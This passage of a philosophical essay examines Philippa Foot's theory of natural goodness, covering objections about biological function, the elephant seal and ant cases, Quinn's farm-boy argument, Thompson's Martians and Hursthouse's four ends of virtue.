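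Infanticide among chimpanzees is a more difficult case, and Lockhart and Lott turn to the research. In 1999 Arcadi and Wrangham reviewed the known killings and found too much variation to explain them with confidence. The killers' sex varied, as did the communities of the killers and victims, and the killers did not always eat the victims. In 2020 Lowe and colleagues tested four hypotheses against 24 years of records from a population in the Budongo Forest in Uganda. If chimpanzees killed infants for meat, they should have eaten the victims completely. If males killed infants to mate with the mothers, they should have spared their own offspring and left the mothers uninjured. The evidence favoured the mating hypothesis. A female doesn't ovulate while she is nursing, so a male who kills her infant makes her fertile again sooner. Lockhart and Lott point out that this explains the behaviour's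 part in the chimpanzee's life cycle but not how the species came to behave this way.

The study refutes the suggestion that no evidence could bear on the question, but it doesn't settle the dispute between Lewens's two naturalists. Its records show what males gain by killing infants, but only in one population, which the researchers describe as highly infanticidal. A naturalist who thought that something had gone wrong in that forest could accept every record and still deny that "the chimpanzee" kills infants. Lockhart and Lott are right that further facts could help, such as the discovery of a toxin that accompanies the killings, but other cases may lack such a clue. Land doubts more generally that Foot has a well-informed way to tell a functional contribution from an accidental one.

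Lockhart and Lott answer the general metaphysical complaint mostly by restating the view, which is fair because Lewens gives no independent argument that only statistics or history could make such judgments true. Their reply to the epistemic complaint adds more. We can reject the claim that chimpanzees fly because it conflicts with other things we know about them, including facts about their arms. But a behaviour found in some groups and not in others may fit equally well into two natural histories, and there Lewens's objection still largely holds.

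### Do biologists find life forms or supply them?

Lewens proposes that we project life forms onto nature, a view he calls Kantian projectivism. He describes an embryologist who studies eggs and sperm. Many never combine, and many of the embryos that do form die early or develop in unusual ways. She could not explain every outcome separately, so she treats certain outcomes as the proper end-points of development and organises her research around them. She needs these end-points to do her work, but she supplies them herself. Lewens writes that, strictly speaking, there are no life forms, only "token organisms with spectacular variability".

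Lockhart and Lott object that the embryologist is using the idea of a life form before the projecting is supposed to begin. Calling something an egg describes it by its part in reproduction. Lewens has accepted that nobody can recognise an organism without thinking of its life form, so he can't also describe an observer who recognises organisms before thinking of any life forms.

This is a good objection to the story, but a projectivist could instead say that we project organisms as well as their forms. Lockhart and Lott admit that perhaps nothing in Foot or Thompson rules this out. They reply that on such a view even the difference between a plant and a rock would be our own contribution, and that anyone who believes this has to argue for it. If they are right, life forms are as real as the distinction between living and non-living things, and Foot needs little more than that for her claims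 about oaks.

Whether working biologists use the idea is a separate question. Lockhart and Lott picked an article from the journal *Cell* more or less at random. In it, Li and colleagues (2023) use cells from domestic pigs to examine the protein mesh beneath the membrane of red blood cells. They describe what the mesh does, including how it supports the membrane and how a short filament "acts as a hub" for the fibres around it. If a disease deformed the mesh in 99 per cent of the world's domestic pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract the article, because they were describing how the mesh is built and what it does in a pig, not what is true of most pigs at present. This is good evidence that such descriptions are part of laboratory science as well as field guides.

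Parisa Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, warns against concluding too much from how scientists describe their subject. Organic chemistry began as the study of compounds from plants and animals, which people thought contained a vital force. Chemists then obtained the same compounds from non-living sources, and organic chemistry became the study of carbon compounds, whatever their source. Biologists might likewise stop using the concept of a life form. The Modern Synthesis, the twentieth-century theory that combined Darwin's ideas with genetics, already defines evolution as a change in gene frequencies in a population. Moosavi notes that some biologists and philosophers now want to put the organism back at the centre of evolutionary theory, partly because of discoveries about development and about inheritance that doesn't depend on genetic changes. But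 she adds that their concept of an organism may differ from Thompson's.

### What makes pumping the heart's function?

The *Cell* article makes many claims about function, and its bearing on Foot's view depends on what a function is. Philosophers of biology have three main accounts of function. According to *Rethinking Biological Functions*, the causal-role and selected-effects accounts have dominated the debate since the 1980s. The organisational account is more recent. All three imply that the heart's function is to pump blood, but for different reasons.

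| Account | Why pumping is the heart's function | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Causal-role | Pumping is what the heart contributes to a capacity of the larger system, such as circulation | The choice of capacity seems to depend on what interests the investigator |
| Selected-effects | Hearts helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce by pumping, which is why animals have hearts now | What the heart contributes today makes no difference to its function |
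| Organisational | Pumping keeps the body alive, and the body in turn keeps the heart alive | The account has trouble saying when a part that still contributes is working badly |

The causal-role account is the most permissive. It lets someone interested in diagnosis give the heart's thumping a function too, because the sound helps doctors diagnose disease. The account also has difficulty explaining why a stopped heart, which contributes nothing to circulation, is failing at its function rather than having none.

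The selected-effects account handles both cases easily. Natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped blood, not because they thumped, and a stopped heart keeps that function because it has the same ancestry. But Moosavi, in *From Biological Functions to Natural Goodness*, points out that physiologists, anatomists and neuroscientists mostly ascribe functions to parts based on what they do now. Millum would answer that a part's function can depend on its history even if the people who discover the function never think about that history.

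The organisational account explains a function by what happens within the life of a single animal. The heart sends blood round the body, the blood carries nutrients to the cells, and some of those cells make up the heart. The heart's pumping therefore helps to explain why that same heart continues to exist. Lockhart and Lott, like Moosavi, see a resemblance between this account and Foot's.

### The elephant seals

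Male elephant seals fight one another for control of a group of females, and the females will mate only with the winner. The fights often injure the males and sometimes kill them. William FitzPatrick made the seals a test case in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000). The genes behind the fighting spread because males that fought left more offspring than those that didn't. FitzPatrick concluded that fighting has a biological function although it is bad for the seals. He held that the ultimate end of every biological function is the replication of genes, and that the welfare of the organism is at most a common by-product.

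Lott (2012), in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, defends Foot. As Moosavi reports his answer, an elephant seal flourishes by living the life of an elephant seal, which is not the same as being safe or comfortable. That life includes reproducing, and males come to reproduce by fighting. The injuries therefore don't show that fighting is at odds with flourishing, any more than they did for the bull elk. FitzPatrick had also argued that without evolutionary history nobody could distinguish a real function from a lucky benefit. Lott replies that we can distinguish them by the characteristic life cycle of the species.

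Lott's answer works for the seals, because Foot counted reproduction among the ends of an animal's life. Moosavi thinks FitzPatrick has a stronger case in the ants. In many ant colonies, the queen and her sterile daughters, the workers, conflict over how many males and females the colony raises. This conflict comes from differences in relatedness. A male ant develops from an unfertilised egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm carry the same genes. If the queen mated with one male, two of her daughters share all the genes they inherited from their father and, on average, half of those they inherited from their mother. Their relatedness is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾, while a worker's relatedness to her brother is only ¼. Genes in the workers therefore spread best if the colony invests three times as much in females as in males, but genes in the queen spread best if it invests equally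 in both.

When workers shift food from their brothers to their sisters, this does not help them survive, they have no offspring, and the colony need not reproduce more than before. FitzPatrick can say what the behaviour is for, but it seems to have no function given Foot's list of ends. She could accept this and say that she was using "function" in another sense. Land similarly suggests that one animal can belong both to a biological kind, whose function is to spread genes, and to a species in Foot's sense, whose function is to survive and reproduce. The two descriptions would not conflict, but Foot would then need a reason to judge the animal by one rather than the other.

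### A dilemma about function

In *Nothing in Ethics Makes Sense Except in the Light of Evolution?* (2017), Jay Odenbaugh argues that Foot's followers have no acceptable account of function. If they adopt the selected-effects account, harmful human traits that selection favoured will count as naturally good. If they adopt any other, their theory is no longer naturalistic and becomes a form of vitalism, the doctrine that a special force animates living things. Rejecting the selected-effects account would also deprive them of an answer to Lewens, since under that account evolutionary history could settle which descriptions of a species are true.

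The charge of vitalism is weak. A vital force is supposed to make things happen that chemistry alone would not, and Lockhart and Lott don't claim that life forms do this. Enzymes from the pancreas break down protein by ordinary chemistry, and the idea of a life form lets us understand this chemistry as digestion. But Odenbaugh can drop this charge and keep his main premise, that the selected-effects account is "the only good theory we have of normative natural functions". Moosavi challenges that premise by arguing that biologists also ascribe organisational functions, and that these presuppose flourishing in Foot's sense.

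Some organisational theorists have tried to define functions in purely causal terms. They require the system's own activity to help keep it in existence. To exclude things like a candle flame, whose heat melts the wax that feeds it, they also require different parts of the system to contribute in different ways. Moosavi takes a counterexample from the philosopher Justin Garson. In panic disorder, an attack makes the sufferer watch anxiously for bodily sensations and avoid the places where attacks have happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that her fears are unfounded. These mechanisms help the disorder persist in different ways, yet doctors treat them as signs of dysfunction. Moosavi argues that a disorder, unlike an organism, has no good of its own, and that a part has an organisational function only if it benefits a system that can do well or badly.

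She then argues that doing well can't simply mean staying alive. An animal may survive with a heart that beats irregularly. Calling this a malfunction because it narrows the range of conditions in which the animal can survive requires a standard for how wide that range ought to be, and the standard differs between kinds. A sloth that can't outrun a predator as a deer can isn't malfunctioning. People with Laron syndrome, whose bodies don't respond to growth hormone, are very short and prone to metabolic problems, but they have a normal lifespan and an unusually low risk of cancer and type 2 diabetes. Doctors still regard their unresponsive receptors as defective, so survival is not the only consideration. Moosavi concludes that judgments of malfunction rely on an idea of what it is for an organism of a certain kind to do well, including how it grows and develops, and she identifies this idea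 with Foot's flourishing.

Odenbaugh's premise looks too strong in light of this work. Biologists find it useful to identify some functions without reference to past selection, and *With Kant, Beyond Kant* presents the organisational approach as an attempt to give a naturalistic account of purpose in living things. But on Moosavi's version, flourishing can't be defined in purely causal terms, which is what made Odenbaugh suspicious. She answers that if an oak flourishes at all, its flourishing is surely part of nature, so we need only ask whether flourishing exists. If biologists can't explain organisms without it, we have reason to think it does.

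Her claim that they can't is less certain than she suggests. A selected-effects theorist can also explain why the receptors in Laron syndrome are defective. Such receptors became established because they responded to growth hormone, so one that doesn't respond is malfunctioning, however long the person lives. The same reasoning applies to the irregular heart. These cases count against a purely causal version of the organisational account, but they don't show that only an appeal to flourishing could repair it.

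Moosavi also accepts that organisational functions cover only self-maintenance, which is one part of flourishing. Fighting does not help a bull elephant seal maintain himself, and a peacock's tail does not keep the peacock alive. Some organisational theorists add a separate clause for traits that help produce new organisms, but these traits need not have the feedback that explained the heart, because a trait can produce offspring without helping to preserve the animal that has it. Foot's followers can account for hearts and roots with a kind of function that biologists already use, but they still need a comparable account of the traits that serve reproduction, which are the ones FitzPatrick focuses on.

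## How does Foot extend natural goodness to the human will?

Even if biologists accepted every function Foot needs to attribute to hearts, roots and peacocks' tails, she would still have to show that people's choices can be judged in the same way. An oak doesn't choose how deep its roots grow, but a person who breaks a promise could usually have kept it, and she can ask why she should have.

### What changes with reason

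Foot accepted that reason brings a "sea change" in how we evaluate members of our species. A deer that sees grass eats it without any thought that grass is worth eating. Human beings, she wrote, "go for what they see as good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who turns down a drink or joins a strike acts on some idea of why this is worth doing. She can usually say what the idea is, and it can be mistaken.

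Human beings, unlike deer, can therefore respond to reasons well or badly. Foot told Voorhoeve that virtues are "intelligent dispositions to take certain things as reasons for action". An honest person, for example, treats the fact that a statement is false as a reason not to make it, while a liar gives that fact little or no weight. A vice, on this account, is a defect in how someone responds to reasons. It differs from a weak heart, which may just be bad luck, because a person's choices are her own and others can hold her accountable for them.

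Thompson uses this idea to explain why calling an action unjust seems to claim more than calling it bad manners. Someone who criticises bad manners appeals to a convention, which the person criticised may not care about. Someone who calls an action unjust claims that the person had a real reason not to do it. Philosophers call this further claim normative authority, and they have found it hard to explain. Thompson answers that it concerns how well the person's will and practical reason are working. He writes that the reasons people have are the ones they take account of when they are reasoning well.

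Foot explains reasons in terms of good reasoning, whereas the more familiar view is that reasons come first and good reasoning consists in noticing them. Hlobil and Nieswandt, in *Foot without Achilles' Heel*, set out her view as two claims. First, if a fact is a reason for a person to do something, and nothing outweighs or balances it, she ought to do it. Second, the fact is a reason because moving from it to the action is a sound exercise of practical reason, and human nature determines which exercises are sound. The moral "ought" thus comes from a judgment about a capacity, of the same general type as the judgment that an owl sees well.

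### From needing promises to judging a promise-breaker

Nieswandt's example of Juliet, who promised Romeo that she would collect the children, is a good test of Foot's theory. Anscombe had argued that human life needs the practice of promising, but this left it unclear what Juliet does wrong if she stays at home. We can use Foot's theory to assess her case in four steps, like those used to judge the free-riding wolf.

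1. Human beings need to get one another to do things, and often they can manage it only by relying on one another's word.
2. They can rely on it only if people treat having promised as a reason to act, even when they no longer feel like it. Someone who keeps her word only when it suits her has given other people nothing to rely on.
3. A human being whose practical reason is in good order therefore treats a promise as a reason.
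4. Juliet promised, and nothing important stands in her way, but she stays at home to watch a film. Her will is defective in that respect.

The verdict is about how Juliet reasons, so it doesn't depend on what happens to the children. If a neighbour picks them up, she has been lucky, as a slow deer is lucky if its coat hides it. Her reason for going is that she promised. The human need for promising explains why that is a reason, but she can act well without thinking about that need. Foot did think that people should have some grasp of the explanation, and that they could easily get it, since anyone can ask "How could we get on without justice?" Eckert (2025) makes a similar point about Anscombe, that nobody has to do sociology to understand what it means to keep a promise.

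The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare, one of the opponents Foot had in mind in 1945, explained the obligation to keep promises differently. According to Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command, 4.4.3, "The Good Promise-Keeper"*, he held that someone who sincerely promises thereby subscribes to the rule that promises bind. The promiser supplies the moral principle, so nobody has deduced an obligation from a fact. Foot thought the obligation could be deduced from facts about the human form of life. On her account, therefore, a swindler's will is defective even if he has never accepted the rule.

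Foot would have argued for rights in the same way. She told Voorhoeve that society depends on a strict rule against killing someone and taking his tools, but that nobody could seriously claim a right not to be annoyed, because freedom from annoyance isn't important enough in human life.

The second step is the most open to challenge. A man might keep his promises except when he is certain that nobody will suffer or find out. Alone with a dying friend, he promises to publish the friend's poems, and after the funeral he throws them away. The practice of promising could survive many people like him. Foot could reply that someone who accepts a promise needs it to settle what the other person will do, and that for this man the matter is never quite settled. This describes well what the friend wanted from him, but it doesn't show that human life would go worse if people made this one exception,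 and the argument from need seems to require that.

Anselm Müller raises a broader doubt by describing a theoretical sceptic, who questions whether human need can account for every moral requirement (Settegast, 2019, *John Hacker-Wright (ed.): Philippa Foot on Goodness and Virtue*). Anscombe herself thought that some requirements, perhaps including the absolute prohibition on murder, have a "mystical" value that goes beyond usefulness.

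Foot wrote that it isn't always rational to keep a promise. On her view, an unexpected chance to do something a person has wanted all her life may outweigh a trivial promise. This is why the fourth step needs the condition that nothing important stands in Juliet's way.

### Why childlessness is different from infertility

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot refused to judge human choices by the ends she used for plants and animals, on the ground that "human good is not the same as plant or animal good". Judging by those ends would have meant condemning people who decide not to have children, because human beings reproduce and a person who refuses to would be like a wolf that refuses to hunt. Some readers have nonetheless taken her to mean something of this kind.

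Foot judges infertility as she would judge poor eyesight, as the failure of a bodily capacity that has a part in the human life cycle. A decision not to have children is an exercise of practical reason, so she judges it by how the person has responded to the reasons for and against. Someone who stays childless to look after a disabled brother, or because other work matters more to her, may have weighed those reasons properly. If a woman marries a man who longs for children and lets him believe for years that she wants them too, the deceit rather than the childlessness makes her choice defective. Foot treats survival the same way, since justice can require a person to give up the chance of children or even his life.

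The Stanford Encyclopedia adopts Lott's formula that nature is normative for our reasoning but not directly for our actions. An animal's life form determines what it should do, whereas the human life form determines what it is to deliberate well, and people must then work out what to do by deliberating.

This lets Foot avoid an absurd conclusion, but it makes her standard harder to state. She can say what an oak's roots are for, but if the human good is not survival and reproduction, she needs another account of it. Defining it as "whatever people choose when they reason well" would be circular, because she explains good reasoning by the human good. She admitted to Voorhoeve that the idea was difficult and suggested approaching it through deprivation. Her essay "Euthanasia" (1977) shows what she might have meant. It lists some goods that a life needs if it is to be good for the person living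 it: not being driven to work far beyond one's capacity, having the support of a family or community, being able to more or less satisfy one's hunger, having hopes for the future, and being able to lie down to rest at night. We don't need a theory of virtue to see that people suffer without these goods. The list gives her standard some content, but it doesn't explain how to weigh one good against another.

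### Two changes of mind about reasons

If vice is a defect in responding to reasons, even a person with no wish to be just must have reason to be just. Foot was unsure of this for much of her career and reversed her position twice.

In "Moral Beliefs" (1959), Foot argued that the virtues benefit the people who have them. Everyone has reason to avoid injuring their hands, because they will need them for almost anything they want to do. She thought people needed the virtues in much the same way, because they pursue their aims among others who can help or hinder them. The obvious objection was that people sometimes suffer greatly for acting justly, a situation she called the tight corner. She answered that we should look at the value of being a just person, not at what someone loses by a single just act.

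She gave this up in "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" (1972). A hypothetical imperative tells someone what to do given a purpose that he has, as a traveller ought to buy a ticket to New York if he wants to go there. Rules of etiquette, such as the rule against discussing money, are stated without reference to anyone's purposes. Yet a man who doesn't mind seeming rude has no reason to obey them, and Foot now claimed that moral rules were no different. Someone who rejects morality, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She still thought that everyone has reason to look after his own interests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot*, she blamed the failure of her earlier view on justice, which can require people to act against their interests. The *Notes* add that the earlier view already had an answer to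 this, and that she never explained what was wrong with it.

Foot's theory of natural goodness meant she had to reconsider whether a villain has a reason to be just. If he has none, then nothing is wrong with his practical reason when he ignores justice, so his vice can't be a defect in it.

### Quinn's question and the farm boy

Foot found her way out in an argument by her friend Warren Quinn. *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), her last published essay, explains his argument through a letter. On 3 February 1944, a farm boy from the Sudetenland wrote to his parents that he and a friend, Gustave G., were going to die because they had refused to sign up for the SS. He said they would rather die than "stain our consciences with such deeds of horror". Foot asks whether their choice was rational, and on what theory of rationality anyone could show that it was.

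On one popular theory, a choice is rational if it serves the chooser's present desires. The farm boy did say that he would rather die. But if that is enough to make his choice rational, every choice is rational simply because someone makes it. It would also be unrealistic to suppose that he no longer wanted to live or feared being hanged. On a rival theory, a choice is rational if it serves the chooser's own good over his whole life. Its defenders can point out that an SS man might suffer remorse and lose his capacity for innocent pleasures. Foot thought that these harms were real, but that anyone who claims they must always outweigh the loss of life itself has decided the answer in advance.

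Philosophers had usually begun with a theory like one of these and tried to fit moral action into it. Quinn asked why, on such a theory, we should care about practical rationality. People treat it as a kind of master virtue that settles what to do, but on either theory it could permit or even require disgraceful acts, since a man with cruel desires would be rational to satisfy them efficiently. Foot concluded that "rationality must pass the test of morality", as she put it to Voorhoeve, so if a theory makes the farm boy's refusal look irrational, we should reject the theory.

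Foot thought that other reasons can outweigh moral considerations, such as the fact that someone has promised or that a statement is false. She thought, for example, that a soldier in enemy hands could rightly lie to save himself. But she claimed that once we have concluded that an act really would be shameful, as joining the SS would have been, no sound theory of rationality could imply that we should do it.

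Foot says that she is addressing a "moral doubter", who is sure that the farm boy acted well but can't see what reason he had. The argument is strong for that reader because he already accepts the judgment she uses to test the theories. She sets aside Thrasymachus, who denies in Plato's *Republic* that justice is a virtue at all, and Quinn's argument would not persuade him.

Voorhoeve suggested instead that rationality which only helps people pursue what they care about can still be important to them, because the ends it serves are theirs. This is a fair answer to Quinn's question, but if rationality does only this, showing that the farm boy acted irrationally no longer shows that he should have acted differently.

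Foot responded with the example of a young smoker who doesn't care about the chance of getting lung cancer in twenty years. Voorhoeve was inclined to say that the smoker fails to recognise something he should. If so, people have at least some reasons that don't depend on what they care about, and Foot challenged Voorhoeve to explain why prudence should supply such reasons when justice and charity don't. Her own theory treats all three alike because human beings need them all. The challenge is awkward for anyone who thinks that prudence supplies such reasons but justice doesn't, as Foot herself did in 1972. A thoroughgoing Humean, who thinks all reasons depend on what people care about, can still reply that the smoker makes no mistake. Foot answered that the smoker is plainly being silly, and that we should keep that judgment and fit the theory of reasons to it.

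The argument also completes Foot's reply to Baggini about the duty to look after children. She can agree that someone who denies the duty makes no logical error, but she objects that he doesn't treat a child's need as a reason to act, which a human being who reasons well would do.

### Would injustice be a vice in a Martian?

If practical reason is a capacity like sight or running, the standard for it should vary between life forms, and Thompson accepts that it does. He imagines Martians who think, make judgments and act on them, but considerations of justice play no part in the structure of their life together. Callicles was wrong that taking justice seriously is a vice in human beings, but he might be exactly right about Martians. Thompson suggests that Foot, Anscombe and Hursthouse should "confess to immoralism about the Martians".

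He argues that nothing in the concept of a reasoning creature guarantees that justice will matter to it. He doesn't claim to know what Martian virtue would be, and says we have no more idea of what would count as a reason for a Martian than of what would count as good eyesight in one. On his view, claims about what there is reason to do can extend at most to everyone who shares our life form. Strictly speaking, that excludes even "twin humans", creatures exactly like us who evolved separately on another planet, although their standards would presumably match ours.

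This does not make morality optional for people. Hlobil and Nieswandt point out that evolution might have produced a slightly different species with a different standard, but that each of us is human and could not have been anything else. It also does not bring back the stand-off with the Nazis that troubled Foot in 1945, because the Nazis were human beings, so the same standard applies to them. Foot accepted that some norms vary with a society's way of life, but she told Voorhoeve that people everywhere need courage, temperance and wisdom.

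Still, this is a drawback. Suppose a Martian fully understands what pain is to a human being and tortures a person for amusement. We could fear it and fight it, but if Martians are as Thompson imagines, we could not say that it was reasoning badly or had a bad will. Many people are more confident that such an act would be wrong than they are of any theory about life forms. The reverse case is less troubling, because a person who tortured a Martian would still be subject to the human standard, and we don't usually think that cruelty is a virtue when the victim belongs to another species.

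Matthias Haase has proposed a way to avoid this problem. Settegast reports that Haase takes from Marx the idea of a general category of life that is conscious of itself in acting, of which human beings may be only one species. Haase suggests that conflict between the wills of such creatures can't be inevitable, so justice might hold within every rational species and perhaps between them. Settegast reasonably worries that this moves the ground of justice from the human form to rational life as such, which is close to Kant's view. A follower of Foot who wants to condemn the Martian has to find grounds for doing so in reason itself, and would then no longer need the human form to explain why justice is a virtue in us.

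### Why be a good human being?

John McDowell argues in "Two Sorts of Naturalism" (1995) that our ability to reason poses a problem for Foot's project. He imagines a wolf that acquires reason. It learns that wolves need to hunt together, but it can now think of alternatives, such as idling through the hunt and still taking its share of the meat. If it asks why it should pull its weight, the fact that wolves need to cooperate doesn't answer the question. One reason is that natural-historical judgments allow exceptions, so the wolf can't infer what it needs itself from "wolves need to cooperate". McDowell's deeper point is that reason allows and even obliges us to "step back" from our nature and ask whether we should follow it.

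David Copp and David Sobel ask Foot why anyone should especially care about being a good human being. A thing can fall short of the standard for its kind without this being regrettable. For example, it makes sense to say that all the land mines in a field are defective and that this is how they should be.

Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that Foot asked whether we have reason to aim at what a good human being aims at, such as keeping faith and doing others good rather than harm. She never asked anyone to aim at being a good human being. In their view, Copp and Sobel confuse a reason for acting with the explanation of why it is a reason. Juliet's reason is her promise, and facts about the human form help explain why the promise is a reason.

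The title of their paper alludes to a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles adds the premise that it follows from the others. When he adds it, the tortoise asks for another, and so on without end. The same kind of regress would arise if a promise gave Juliet a reason only once she had a further reason to care about promises, or about being a good human being. Foot had said that someone who asks for a reason to act rationally is asking for one "where reasons must a priori have come to an end".

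This disposes of the question in the form in which Copp and Sobel ask it.

The wolf could also agree that reasons come to an end somewhere and ask why its nature, a product of evolution, should determine where. Foot herself discussed the rules of duelling, according to which a man has reason to fire back when his opponent has fired. He can ask whether those rules deserve any respect, and it is fair to ask why the standards of human nature should be different.

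Lott's formula about reasoning and action applies to this version. The wolf regards its nature as a demand to hunt, which its reason then assesses from outside. According to Lott, human nature instead determines what counts as assessing such a demand well, so a person who steps back from her inclinations is still using human practical reason and subject to its standard. Thompson's view of the Martians also suggests that a wolf that could deliberate would have a different life form from other wolves, so it would be right not to treat their needs as decisive. What would count as good reasoning in such a wolf is as unclear to us as what would count as good reasoning in a Martian.

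Hlobil and Nieswandt add that people can choose whether to take up duelling, but nobody chooses the standard by which their reasoning is good or bad. They also deny that we must be able to see from within our own reasoning what makes that standard correct, because an explanation of why something is a reason only has to be true. For example, everyone may go on inferring "q" from "p" and "if p, then q", even though philosophers disagree about what makes the inference valid.

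McDowell's supporters could respond that practical reason has a standard that doesn't depend on human nature, and that we can recognise it simply by reasoning. Hlobil and Nieswandt say this leads to a stalemate, because it assumes what Foot denies. They are right, but their defence of Foot has the same problem. It shows that her view is coherent and that the wolf's question doesn't refute it, but it gives no independent argument that the human form sets the standard.

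Müller considers a sceptic who accepts the whole theory and agrees that breaking his promise would be a defect in his practical reason, but breaks it anyway. Müller thinks Foot's difficulty here is less in getting from "is" to "ought" than in getting from knowing in theory what one ought to do to being committed to doing it. Jennifer Frey worries about a related objection, that moral judgments must be able to produce action, while judgments of natural goodness are not made for that purpose and so have nothing to do with morality.

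Hlobil and Nieswandt accept that Foot's judgments about the human form don't move people to act, and they doubt that studying *Natural Goodness* makes readers better people. But people sometimes act in ways they know to be irrational, and this is no objection to an account of what rationality requires. Müller also wants to explain how people come to be moved, and he turns to Aquinas, who held that human beings have a natural disposition, synderesis, to recognise the most basic moral requirements in practice without having to prove them. For Müller this disposition is part of human nature and develops as a person matures. If he is right, he has explained how most people come to be moved by a promise, but his account offers nothing to say to someone in whom the disposition never developed. Foot accepted this limit because she didn't think it a fault in a theory of reasons that it might not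 affect a sceptic's desires.

### A shared structure or a single kind of judgment?

Judith Crane and Ronald Sandler, in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, accept a good deal of this. They agree with Foot that moral judgments can be true or false and that we judge people, like oaks and toasters, by standards that go with their kind. But they object that these standards have different sources, which for plants and animals is the life cycle of the species. They describe the virtues as the traits that best help us to realise human goods "and other worthwhile ends", among which they count justice, the flourishing of others and the protection of nature. Facts about what sort of creatures we are help determine which traits these are, but the ends go beyond the life of our species. They also point out that there could be moral agents that aren't human, including artificial ones, and conclude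 that the kinds we judge morally are not biological kinds.

Foot's own remarks about childlessness give this objection some support. She says that the human good is not the same as plant or animal good, so she can no longer derive the standard for human choices from the human life cycle in the way she derived the standard for wolves from theirs. Thompson grants that judgments about the will must have many peculiarities, but he replies that two species of judgment can differ and still belong to the same genus, as judgments about sight and judgments about roots do.

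The disagreement is about the role of human needs. For Foot, a promise is a reason because people can't manage without promises. On a view like Crane and Sandler's, a good reasoner can value justice as a worthwhile end and use facts about human needs to work out how to serve it. On both views, Juliet is wrong to stay at home, whatever anyone feels about it. The views differ over the Martians, who could be moral agents in Crane and Sandler's sense and so might be subject to some of the same standards as we are. To show that moral evaluation is natural evaluation, and doesn't just share its structure, Foot needs the claim that the human form alone sets the standard for human reasoning. Hlobil and Nieswandt's defence leaves that claim in a stalemate.

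## How does Hursthouse test a character trait against human nature?

Foot said that the human good is more than survival and reproduction, but she never fully explained what it includes. In *On Virtue Ethics*, Hursthouse names four ends that a virtue must serve, which she arrives at by asking how people evaluate plants and animals. Copp and Sobel (2004), in *Morality and Virtue*, admire her for filling in Foot's "rather skeletal proposal", although they reject the result.

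Hursthouse tests character traits, not single actions. A reader's summary of her tenth chapter, *on virtue ethics 10*, gives the example of someone who argues for vegetarianism on the grounds that temperance is a virtue and that most people who eat meat do so out of greed. Her test applies only to the claim that temperance is a virtue.

### From plants to social animals

We judge a plant's parts, such as its roots, and its operations, such as drawing water from the soil, by whether they help the plant survive and its species continue. In animals, we can also evaluate actions, feelings and desires. Since these animals can enjoy themselves and suffer, Hursthouse adds a third end, the pleasure and freedom from pain characteristic of their kind. For social animals she adds a fourth, the good functioning of the group. Settegast explains in *Good Reasons and Natural Ends* that a group functions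 well if living in it helps its members achieve the other three ends.

| Living thing | What we evaluate | Ends it should serve |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | Parts and operations | Individual survival; continuance of the species |
| Animals with feelings | The same, plus actions, and emotions and desires | The same, plus characteristic pleasure and freedom from pain |
| Social animals | The same as for other animals with feelings | The same, plus the good functioning of the social group |
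| Human beings, judged ethically | Actions from reason, emotions and desires, and some actions from inclination | The same four |

A trait has to serve these ends together. For example, an animal that gives an alarm call draws a predator's attention to itself, but on Hursthouse's scheme the habit is good because it protects the group.

Copp and Sobel use the vet to argue that this list doesn't follow from science. An evolutionary biologist might say that an animal functions well when it does whatever spreads its genes. A naturalist might judge parrots by what is typical in their historical range, even if escaped parrots living elsewhere need different traits. Copp and Sobel suspect that we would prefer Hursthouse's list only because it resembles the way we already judge people. If so, we can't use the list to defend those judgments to someone who disputes them.

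Brown (2005), in *Really Naturalizing Virtue*, tries to give the list a scientific basis. He treats pleasure and a well-functioning group as means to survival and reproduction, which are our ultimate ends because we evolved to have them. But he admits this wouldn't show that reproductive success is good. Settegast instead says that the comparison with animals only helps to bring out how people already reason about what to do. That is consistent with the rest of Hursthouse's view, but it means giving up any independent argument from wolves to people.

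Copp and Sobel also ask why we should judge ourselves as members of a species rather than as mammals or rational agents. Settegast answers the question about mammals with the philosopher John Lemos's point that a lion can be a good mammal only by being a good lion. On rational agents, Hursthouse replies that the bare idea of a self-conscious being contains too little for us to work out what a good one would be like. A Kantian would dispute this, because Kant tried to derive morality from the idea of a rational agent alone.

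### What changes with reason

A deer can't decide to live differently from other deer, but people raise children, share out work and enjoy themselves in very different ways, and they can ask whether almost any of these ways is good. Hursthouse therefore denies that nature settles how people should live, though it does for deer. For instance, what women have mostly done so far doesn't determine what a good woman does.

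Hursthouse finds only one way of life characteristic of human beings, a "rational way", which is any way "that we can rightly see as good". The word "rightly" makes the description normative. If a man mistakenly sees revenge as good, he isn't living in the characteristically human way, however many people agree with him. She accepts that a great many human beings are defective by this standard.

A trait can be characteristic of a species without being common in it, as with the jellyfish eggs, most of which die before maturing. Brown makes the same point about character, that dishonesty would not become a virtue even if most people were dishonest. But Hursthouse's description of human life already includes a judgment about which reasons are good, which a cardiologist doesn't need in order to describe what a heart does.

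Brown thinks Hursthouse concedes too much to human variety. He remarks that people invent elaborate meals, but their nutritional needs stay the same. Hursthouse does keep the ends fixed. She considers whether reason gives us a fifth end, such as contemplation or preparing the soul for an afterlife, and decides it doesn't. Reason instead changes how we pursue the four ends we share with other social animals.

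### Honesty passes, and impersonal benevolence may not

Hursthouse's reasons for honesty, which Settegast lists, fit the four ends well. Lies destroy the trust that real friendships need, and such friendships are among the great pleasures of human life. Liars tend to get caught and must constantly watch their words, a worry that honest people are spared. Groups also cooperate more easily when their members trust one another. Science depends on a love of truth, and medicine, for example, keeps people and their children alive.

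Honesty can ruin an honest person, so Hursthouse claims only that it serves these ends by and large. Copp and Sobel reply that selfishness, detachment and caution might also benefit a person by and large. This raises a difficulty for Hursthouse's separate claim that the virtues benefit the people who have them. She can answer better by appealing to the four ends, because a selfish person may prosper but makes the group work less well, as the free-riding wolf does.

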